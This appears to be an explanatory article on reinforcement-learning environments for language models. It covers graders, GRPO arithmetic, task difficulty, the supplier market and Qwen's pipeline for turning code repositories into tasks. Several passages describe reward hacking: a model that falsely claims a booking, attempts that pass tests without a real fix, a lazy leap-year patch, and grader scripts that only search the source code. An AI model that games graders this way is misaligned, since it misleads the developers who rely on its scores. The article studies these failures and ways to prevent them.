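# Reinforcement-learning environments for frontier AI models: how tasks and software become training, and what models learn from them

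## What a training environment is and how a model learns from it

A reinforcement-learning environment is a setting where an AI model acts during training. It may be a code repository, a simulated website, a copy of an office program or a folder of documents, and it includes rules for how the model's actions change it. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers apply this training to language models that have already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment suppliers and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, call making environments and tasks a key bottleneck for further progress.

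### The parts of an environment

Suppose a program lets people log in when they leave the password field empty. A training task built on this bug consists of an instruction (fix the login check), a starting state and a grader that scores the result. The starting state is a saved version of the program's repository, on a machine with the right libraries. Some of the program's automated tests fail because of the bug. The model works through a harness, a program that connects it to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The harness carries out each command and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and issues its next command, perhaps dozens of times, until it stops or uses up its allowance. Then the grader runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the failing tests now pass and the others still do, and 0 otherwise.

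An attempt, which most papers call a "rollout", is one complete try at a task, and its full record is a trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A grader that checked only the agent's final message would reward the claim even if no reservation existed, and training would make the model better at producing such claims.

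One environment can host many tasks. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds, while a coding environment more often has just one task, because preparing another repository costs relatively little. Most mathematics problems hardly need an environment, since the model has no tools and nothing to change, and a program compares its answer with the right one.

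Researchers disagree about whether scoring is part of the environment or the task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment as a set of possible states, the actions open to the model, the rules for moving between states, the observations the model receives, and a reward function. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, instead make the reward function part of the task, along with the starting state and the stopping point. Their division is useful when one environment supports several tasks, such as finding the exit of a maze or patrolling its corridors. The broader definition reflects the model's position, since the files, tools and grader are all outside the model and respond to its actions.

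### Programs, AI judges and reward models

A program grades the login task. Programs can also compare a number with a reference answer, query a database or check a file's format. They are fast, cheap to run and give reproducible results. But tests can pass wrong work (a false positive) when they miss something the instruction required, and they can reject correct work (a false negative). In an example of a false negative from Anthropic's guide, a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore too generous when it describes a reward from running a test suite as "tamper-proof and perfectly aligned".

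No test suite can establish whether a legal memo is persuasive. For free-form work like that, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that receives the attempt and a prompt and returns a score. The prompt usually contains a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points. Developers can change the standard by editing this text. Anthropic warns that AI judges cost more than code-based grading, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders.

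A reward model is also a neural network that produces scores, but it learns its standard from examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes how the company built one for helpfulness. DeepSeek produced pairs of answers to the same request and had another of its models judge each pair four times, with the order of the answers assigned at random. It averaged the verdicts, kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference, and trained a network to predict which answer the judgments favoured. In the more familiar version, people compare the answers. Either way, the network has to infer what counts as better from the pairs, so it can learn accidental patterns as well as the intended ones. DeepSeek made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths, because a network trained on pairs in which the longer answer usually won could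 learn to reward length.

The reward model counts as part of the environment because of its role, even though it is a network much like the model in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model can sit in the agent, where it chooses actions, or in the environment, where it determines what follows from an action and what reward comes back. During a training step, the reward model's weights stay fixed. The learner produces text and receives a number, much as a player presses a key and the score in a video game changes. When training uses only single answers to users' requests, the request and the reward model are practically the whole environment. A flaw in the reward model is then a flaw in the world the learner acts in. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a comparable glitch in a physics simulator, which let a simulated walker move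 along without taking steps. Developers can repair the reward model, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, includes a version of training in which the reward model keeps learning from the main model's newest outputs.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the task's designer intended. Every kind of grader is vulnerable to it, some more than others. DeepSeek graded mathematics, code and logic with rules rather than neural reward models, because it had seen reward hacking of neural reward models in large-scale training. It added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

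Many tasks use more than one kind of grader. For a repair like the login bug, Anthropic says graders usually include unit tests for correctness and a rubric for code quality. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on how it trained its MiMo models, describes office tasks graded on many yes-or-no items. Code checks the items with a definite answer, such as a value in a database, and a language model checks the more open-ended content.

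### One training step

The path from a reward to a changed model is easiest to follow in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. "Policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions. A step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks.
2. The current model attempts each task several times, always from a fresh copy of the starting state. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
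3. The grader gives each attempt a reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the others from the same task and computes an advantage.
5. It changes the weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less so.

The advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, m is the mean reward of the group of attempts at that task, and s is the group's standard deviation.

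Suppose the model attempts the login repair eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean: √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group.

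The same figure applies to every token the model wrote in an attempt, including its reasoning and tool calls, as *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) explains for coding agents. This assigns credit crudely, since a failed attempt might contain forty sensible steps and one mistake that all get −0.58, while a lucky guess in a successful attempt gets +1.73. The method works because training repeats the comparison over many attempts, and steps that tend to help appear more often in the successful ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, which requires a grader that can judge steps.

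Two safeguards keep the model from changing too much at once. First, the training program compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model made the attempt, and stops pushing it further once the change reaches a set limit. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a successful attempt started at a probability of 0.30, the program stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.36. The second safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts away from that of a reference copy, often the model from before this training began.

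GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs an additional network, typically about as large as the main model, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward from several attempts at the same task. This saves memory but requires the model to attempt each task many times. Patel and AJ expected leading labs to keep using their own unpublished variants of PPO, so any particular closed model may not have been trained with exactly this method.

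The amount of text that models generate during training has grown a great deal. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, none longer than 1,024 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, 512 in all. Each step in Xiaomi's run uses 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, which average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the compute, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%.

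The formula uses only relative differences within the group, so multiplying every reward by 100 changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If an AI judge gives half the attempts 0.90 and the other half 0.91, the advantages come out at −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed outright and half had succeeded. Noise in the judge's second decimal place can then affect training as much as the difference between success and failure.

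Rare successes also weigh more than common ones. A lone success has an advantage of +2.65 among eight attempts and +7.94 among 64. When the success is real, this usefully concentrates learning on things the model can barely do. But if the one passing attempt among eight left the login check broken and satisfied the tests some other way, it still gets +2.65, while the seven that tried to fix the check and failed get −0.38 each. Each false positive therefore does the most damage on tasks the model can rarely solve properly.

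### Why difficulty has to fit the model

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, so a group with one uniform score contributes nothing, however many of its attempts were wrong. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on hard problems and that neither bigger batches nor longer runs help. Meanwhile, the model keeps improving at problems it could already solve.

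How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that the grader accepts. If the pass rate is p and the group has N attempts, *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives the chance of a mixed result as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a pass rate of 2%, eight attempts contain at least one success about 15% of the time, and 64 attempts about 73%. Applied to other pass rates, the formula gives these chances of a group that contains both a success and a failure:

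| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

*DRIFT* (2026) reverses the calculation to find the lowest pass rate worth including. If a team accepts that every attempt will fail in half of its groups, it needs tasks with a pass rate of at least 8.3% when it makes eight attempts at each, but only 1.1% when it makes 64.

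The rules of thumb that practitioners gave Barber and Denain fit this arithmetic at the lower end. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At the upper end, a task might be due for retirement once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The table does not explain that number, since 94% of groups of eight are still mixed at 70%. The reason is probably that the same computing power improves the model more on tasks where it has more left to learn. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes the training of a model for physics Olympiad problems, uses the same figure at the start of its run. It measures pass rates with 72 attempts per problem, begins with problems whose pass rate is below 70%, and then raises the difficulty in stages.

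If a model never passes a task, the task may be too hard for it for now, or it may be impossible for anyone because the instruction leaves something out or the grader is faulty. Anthropic advises suspecting the task, because when the strongest models fail all 100 attempts, the task is most often broken. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a zero pass rate is acceptable only if a person has solved it without seeing the answer. They also heard a case for mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model can become able to solve the tasks at 0% as it learns from the others.

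A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it and the length allowed for its answers. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used training collections and had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, attempt each one eight times. It failed every time on 6.3% of them, got mixed results on 12.2%, and solved the rest every time. The problems it always failed or always solved, roughly 88% of the collection, gave it nothing to learn from. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a different model on a harder subset, 32.3% of the problems changed category. Raising the length limit on answers from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, which shows that many of those problems had only required more tokens. Training on the whole collection raised the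 model's average on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, compared with 5.8 points for the best filtered selection.

Measurements from small groups are also rough. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) took 50 problems from each of two mathematics collections, all of which a small model had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, and compared that estimated pass rate of 12.5% with the rate over 128 attempts at each problem. The larger sample gave a lower rate for 24 of the problems from one collection and 15 from the other. Correct answers to those problems were rarer than the groups of eight had suggested, so the one correct answer in each group should have received more weight than it did.

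Developers have a few ways to deal with attempts that teach the model nothing. Xiaomi's training program discards groups of attempts that all pass or all fail, a common practice called dynamic sampling, but only after the model has made the attempts. Partial credit can make some of these groups useful. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work at a computer's command line, replaces the pass-or-fail reward with the fraction of tests passed. With this change, the share of tasks whose rewards varied usefully rose from 49% to 86%. Partial credit also rewards half-finished work, and *SETA* adds a bonus of 0.2 for passing every test. Groups in which every attempt passed can also become informative if the grader considers something besides correctness. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* describes using differences in length for this purpose, and Xiaomi has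 a model compare the quality of the passing solutions. Each addition gives the model more to learn from, but the model can also raise the added scores without doing better work.

### From game simulators to office work

Reinforcement-learning environments are older than language models. Luo and colleagues trace them from toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, through the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, to systems that mastered Go and the strategy game StarCraft II. Actions in these earlier environments included joystick moves and motor forces. Environments for language models keep much of the same design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a coding environment that uses the two central commands of the game simulators, "reset" to restore the starting state and "step" to carry out an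 action and return its result, but its actions and observations are text. Reward hacking also predates language models. In an example that Patel and AJ retell, a robot arm whose reward depended on the height of a red block's bottom face flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale by using human preferences. People compared answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shaped the early chat assistants. A related method, Constitutional AI, used feedback from an AI system that applied written principles. Both methods fit the formal definition of an environment, but Barber and Denain remark that people in the industry tend to treat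 this work as separate because it made less use of tools and often involved different companies.

The present wave began with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a similar method. DeepSeek rewarded its experimental model R1-Zero only for a correct final result and for keeping its reasoning inside the required markers. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although it had no worked solutions to copy in this phase. That result largely explains the demand for tasks whose outcomes can be checked reliably.

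Training then moved on to tool use. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI's o3 could zoom in on a picture, reason about what it found, run a calculation and continue from there. Developers also began to combine many environments in a single run. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that the company's Nemotron 3 Super trained with 21 graders and made about 1.2 million attempts. Xiaomi's 2026 run combined programming, professional work, visual design and cybersecurity. It cost $2.6 million for the larger model, whose score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. Barber and Denain's interviewees saw office work as a major area of growth. According to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, suppliers now invent whole businesses for this kind of training, with financial records, internal emails and even gossip.

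### Testing and imitation in the same environment

An environment can also serve as a test. The model attempts the tasks and the grader scores the attempts, but the weights don't change. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Training and testing call for different pass rates. A task that the model solves every time is useless for GRPO, but Anthropic recommends keeping such tasks in a regression suite, where a sudden failure shows that a later change has damaged one of the model's abilities.

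The remaining use is to produce examples for imitation. A developer lets a capable model work in the environment, keeps trajectories that the grader accepted and trains a model to reproduce them token by token, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It needs only one good trajectory per task, rather than a group of attempts with different rewards, so it is practical where good work is fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader or enough variation between attempts is hard to get. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards it because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. It can also help a model learn from tasks at the edge of its ability. If a model solves a problem once in 64 tries, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about seven times out of eight, but the developer can save the one successful trajectory and train on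 it repeatedly.

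## How AI companies buy environments: suppliers, prices and quality checks

A company that wants its model to learn to work with spreadsheets or tax returns can build the training tasks itself or buy them. By January 2026 more than 35 start-ups had emerged to sell environments, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers.

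### Who makes environments

Some of the start-ups have grown very quickly. Fleet, which sells copies of popular programs, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million late one year to more than $60 million the next, according to a person with knowledge of its funding talks who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Annualised revenue here means the last quarter's revenue times four.

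Their larger competitors are data-labelling companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake. These firms used to sell mainly examples that people had written or judged, and now sell environments too. A founder told Barber and Denain that the firms' main advantage is staff, because they can put specialists on a project faster than an AI lab could hire them. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, an environment start-up.

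AI companies also build environments themselves. They avoid paying a supplier's margin, keep their training priorities secret, and in some fields, such as AI research, already have the expertise. Software companies know their own products best, and several have partnered with AI companies, including Benchling with Anthropic for biology and Shopify and Stripe with OpenAI for shopping. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help make environments or tasks, but do not know the details.

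Suppliers also need raw material for their environments. According to Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*, the data company micro1 buys or licenses firms' emails, written procedures and Slack conversations. Other suppliers pay for private code repositories, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for their code.

Kourabi and Patel report that the labs buy environments in different ways. Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a start-up's first customer, probably because competition among many suppliers lowers prices. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more, and has bought copies of hundreds of websites. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams make many of the buying decisions.

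### What environments cost

Most public knowledge of prices comes from Barber and Denain. Nine of their 18 sources spoke to them on calls and nine answered in writing. Four other people checked the findings without adding to them. The sources are anonymous and some of the prices rest on very few of them:

| Item | Reported price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 | Several interviewees |
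| One unusually complex software task | About $20,000 | Interviewees, who called it rare |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |
| A supply contract | $300,000–500,000, or seven figures a quarter | A researcher and a founder |

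Prices at the top of the market have probably risen since. Later in 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said that high-quality software-engineering tasks were selling for five figures each and that the big labs' data budgets for the year would exceed $10 billion, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. That sum is hard to compare with the $1 billion that Anthropic had earlier discussed spending over a year, because the earlier figure covers one company and only environments.

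Computing still costs AI companies far more than environments do. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though much of that went to serving customers.

A product head at Scale AI, another data company, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures cover only one supplier, and an unusual one, since several labs had mostly stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed much of it. They also don't measure the share of computing that labs devote to reinforcement learning.

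### Why a cheap task can cost more than a good one

Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with the estimated $2,400 a lab spends on computing to train on it. The estimate comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume that the lab uses the task in five runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run.

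A faulty task uses up computing just as a working one does. Suppose all $2,000 tasks work but some $200 tasks are faulty, and each task uses $2,400 of computing. Each expensive task then costs $4,400 in total, and each cheap one costs $2,600. If half the cheap tasks are faulty, the lab pays $5,200 for each one that works. Buying the cheap tasks saves money only if more than 59% of them work.

The result depends heavily on the $2,400 lifetime cost, which is probably too high for most tasks. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues put a typical attempt at 100,000 tokens, and the longer attempts behind the $2,400 were a forecast for the following year. At 100,000 tokens, the lifetime cost is $480, and cheap tasks are the better buy if more than about 27% of them work. At the same price per token, one pass through a task in Xiaomi's 2026 run, with 16 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, would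 cost only $26–36.

The $15 is also a price to customers, and 许 reports gross margins above 85% on such sales, so the computing may cost less than $360. Erdil and two colleagues use the selling price because a lab can't sell the output of chips it is using for training. But this is right only if customers would have bought that output. All three write for Mechanize, which supplies carefully made tasks, so they have an interest in labs paying more.

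A lab can also avoid some of the waste by trying each new task a few times and dropping those that the model always fails. This removes impossible tasks, but not tasks whose grader accepts a wrong shortcut, because the model passes some attempts and fails others, just as it would on a sound task of the right difficulty. Training then strengthens the shortcut, so the lab loses more than the money it spent on computing. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, quotes a former Google researcher, Auriel Wright, who said that researchers refuse broken environments because "they will make our models worse". Dagher adds that a lab sometimes has to throw away the whole training run. Labs therefore have more reason to pay extra to avoid faults that a quick trial would miss.

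### What buyers check, and why quality falls with volume

Buyers most consistently ask for a grader that the model can't cheat. They also want realistic tasks of suitable and varied difficulty that draw on shared skills, so that practice on one helps with others. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers "vibe code a buggy website" (have a language model write it with little checking) that is useless for training. For coding, buyers increasingly want environments that simulate the whole workplace, with a project tracker and a code editor as well as the repository. Halfway through a task, the model might receive a message asking for a different feature.

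Building an environment is mostly engineering, but each task needs someone who knows the work and where current models fail. Founders said such people are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A contractor may have a language model write the task without telling the supplier. Someone else has to confirm that the reference answer is right and that the grader accepts good work and rejects shortcuts, which one founder said takes "many many iterations". A supplier that doubles its contractors therefore needs many more skilled reviewers. One founder said this need, rather than a lack of demand, was limiting the company's revenue.

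Building tasks can take a lot of labour. Dagher reports that Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, spend five to ten days each constructing simulated firms for one set of test tasks, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 days of work.

Suppliers often don't know whether a customer used their tasks for reinforcement learning or for imitation, so it is harder for them to learn which tasks were useful. Mercor has published a result from training an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. The result shows that expert-made tasks can improve a model, but it comes from the seller and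 includes no comparison with a cheaper set.

### American suppliers and Chinese labs

American suppliers' business with Chinese labs became a political issue in 2026. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to such work, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery. Data it obtained showed that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen. The evidence for the other companies varies, and EconoTimes notes that the list does not establish that all nine sold environments.

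The most quoted figure is that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Sales that can be traced to particular suppliers are much smaller. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese labs, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Forbes put China's share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at 2%, or about $40 million a year at the rate Mercor had reached by June. Mercor's chief executive has since said it is under 1%, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. If the $500 million is right, most of it must go to suppliers whose Chinese sales are not public. The trade may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia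 Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an Asian office that would seek more Chinese customers.

Suppliers have good reason to sell the same product to many buyers, because a second sale costs them almost nothing and a task loses value as models improve. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* describes standardised, "off-the-shelf" datasets as especially profitable for this reason. Buyers can benefit too, since an environment that Anthropic or OpenAI has already used is less likely to be faulty.

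ChinaTalk argues that this saves Chinese labs scarce computing power, because generating attempts takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning and needs fast memory that Chinese chips lack. But a lab saves only the attempts it would have wasted on bad purchases, since it still has to generate attempts in every environment it keeps. An exclusive contract stops a supplier from reselling the same product, but the supplier can still apply what it learned to a similar one. Specialised data can also be stolen, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats a 2026 breach at Mercor as a threat to the American lead in such data.

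It is uncertain how much the purchases have helped. Kourabi and Patel believe access to Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no measurements.

Dagher makes the fullest case for restricting sales to Chinese developers. American law already bars the bulk sale of Americans' personal data to China, but it doesn't cover data that isn't about individuals, which includes most training data. Dagher proposes a new executive order that would ban sales to listed Chinese developers and require suppliers to check who owns their other customers. Openly published datasets would be exempt. Dagher argues that enforcement should be practical because, by one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, and each has only a handful of well-known customers. An advocacy group, Consumer Action for a Strong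 Economy, also wants closer scrutiny of federal contractors. It cites Surge, which has worked for the US Army and Air Force and, according to Forbes, supplies Tencent. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, which Tencent disputes.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues against restrictions in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI*, saying they would raise costs for both countries, make American suppliers look unreliable and push China towards self-reliance. But the last point has independent support. Kourabi and Patel found Chinese venture capital firms trying to set up domestic suppliers, and a ban would give those suppliers a ready market. Chinese labs can also train on the answers of American models, a cheaper method called distillation.

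Dagher accepts that some data would get through and thinks raising China's costs is enough. How well a ban would work then depends largely on how quickly Chinese suppliers could catch up. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's, which suggests that a ban would cause real delay at first. The security argument is strongest for environments that teach hacking or biology, but ChinaTalk did not establish that any of the reported sales included such environments.

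### How the market steers what models learn

One founder told Barber and Denain that demand for office tasks is growing because labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. For example, businesses pay people to file expense reports, and a program can check the totals. Math tasks are cheap to make and easy to score, but some interviewees thought their share might be shrinking because math skills carry over less well to other work. Coding is valuable and easy to test, and it remains in the greatest demand. But tests don't distinguish a well-designed solution from a clumsy one that also passes, so a model that learns only from tests gets little practice in making good design choices.

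The cost of each attempt also favours skills that a model can practise entirely in software. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, compared with $480 for 64 of the very long coding attempts that Erdil and colleagues assumed.

Labs also differ in what they buy. Scale's product head told Kantrowitz that the labs' models were diverging as some labs concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer uses. The executive also thought that reinforcement learning only partly helps a model with tasks it has not practised, so a lab that spends its budget on accounting tasks may get a model that is good at accounting but not much better at booking concert tickets.

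## Software repositories turned into coding tasks: the Qwen pipeline

Coding tasks are in the greatest demand, and much of the raw material for them is free. Public repositories record millions of cases where a programmer fixed a problem and added tests to check the fix. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team automatically turned such records into 807,693 training tasks. Little more than a year earlier, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, all in Python.

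### From a merged change to a task

The pipeline starts with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository that its maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the code. Many pull requests link to an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature.

Suppose a calendar library treats 1900 as a leap year. (A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was one and 1900 wasn't.) A user opens an issue complaining that February 1900 has 29 days. A programmer then submits a pull request that corrects the rule and adds a test for that month. The pipeline turns the merged change into a task as follows:

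1. A language model splits the change into a fix patch (the corrected rule) and a test patch (the new test). The pipeline discards pull requests without tests and any that overlap with the benchmarks the team uses to measure its models.
2. The pipeline restores the repository to its broken state and adds the test patch. It also deletes later entries from the repository's history, because they contain the answer.
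3. A building agent, which is a language model with access to a command line, installs what the program needs inside a container, an isolated package of software that can be copied for each attempt.
4. The agent writes a script to serve as the grader. The script runs the programmer's tests, or a new test if those are hard to run on their own, and returns a code for success or failure.
5. The pipeline runs the script on the broken code and again with the fix patch applied. It keeps the script only if it fails the first time and passes the second. Otherwise, the agent sees the result and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns.

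Running a script twice is much easier than checking directly whether someone has set up an unfamiliar program correctly. Letting the agent learn from failed checks raised its success rate on held-out pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can pass this check without running the program. The agent could write one that searches the source file for the text of the new leap-year rule, which is absent before the fix and present after it. That script would reject a correct rule that was worded differently, and accept a broken program that contained the expected text. A language model therefore reads each script while the agent is still working and rejects those that only search the code. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished broken from fixed code in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed this inspection. Qwen's own building model, trained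 to imitate successful builds, reached 82.5% and 78.4%.

The team collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. It removed very large ones and those without tests, and favoured those with a linked issue, which left about 1 million. The agent built a working environment for 75.9% of these, producing 717,122 tasks. Another 90,571 tasks come from pull requests with no linked issue and use the pull request's title and description as the instruction. Together, the tasks cover nearly 53,000 repositories. A quarter are in Python and under 5% are in C or C++. On the benchmark, the model that builds the environments succeeded only 57.5% of the time in C and C++.

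Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of repository repairs in several programming languages, from about 32% to 42%.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

In the calendar example, the test for February 1900 is a fail-to-pass test, because it fails on the broken code and passes after the fix. It shows that the reported problem is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the fix, and guards behaviour that already worked. Suppose the library already had two such tests, and a model submits a lazy patch that gives February 28 days in every year:

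| Test | Broken code | Programmer's fix | Lazy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1900 has 28 days | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| February 2023 has 28 days | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| February 2024 has 29 days | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The lazy patch would have earned the reward if the fail-to-pass test had been the only test. Qwen's script returns a single pass-or-fail result for all the tests it runs, so one fail-to-pass test is enough to satisfy the before-and-after check. How well the grader detects damage to older behaviour depends on which other tests the agent put in the script.

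### Planting bugs in working code

The Qwen team's other method needs no pull request. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model with downloadable weights, describes how the team deliberately introduced bugs into repositories that other researchers had already made runnable. A language model rewrites some of the code, and fixed rules alter other parts. In the calendar library, for example, the pipeline might delete the exception for years divisible by 400.

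The pipeline keeps a bug only if existing tests fail because of it and pass again when it is removed. A model then writes an issue report describing the bug, such as "February 2000 has only 28 days". The pipeline leaves out the test files that expose the bug, so the model in training can't work out the fix from them. This method produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages, roughly as many as the team got from pull requests.

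Planting bugs produces far more tasks per environment than using pull requests. SWE-smith, an earlier collection that Qwen built on, has 59,136 tasks from 128 repositories, or about 460 per repository, according to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026). Qwen's pull-request tasks average about 15 per repository.

But planted bugs are less varied, because existing tests must already catch each one. Chen and colleagues argue that artificial bugs also miss much of the complexity of real ones. Many planted bugs may be of little use to a particular model. To train a small Qwen model on SWE-smith, *Agent Lightning v1.0* first removed tasks with missing parts or more than 200 tests. It then filtered the rest again because their difficulty was so uneven, which left about 6,000 tasks for training and 400 for testing.

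For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team combined its own tasks with open collections and dropped those that were too easy or whose failures were unreliable. It also penalised the model for running out of turns or writing malformed tool calls. During training, the model's average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The tests score only the final code, so reading and checking more does not lower the model's score as long as it finishes within the turn limit.

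### How Kuaishou's AutoBuilder differs

Other teams have built similar pipelines. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes one that assigns the environment, the tests and the problem description to three separate agents. That pipeline produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests.

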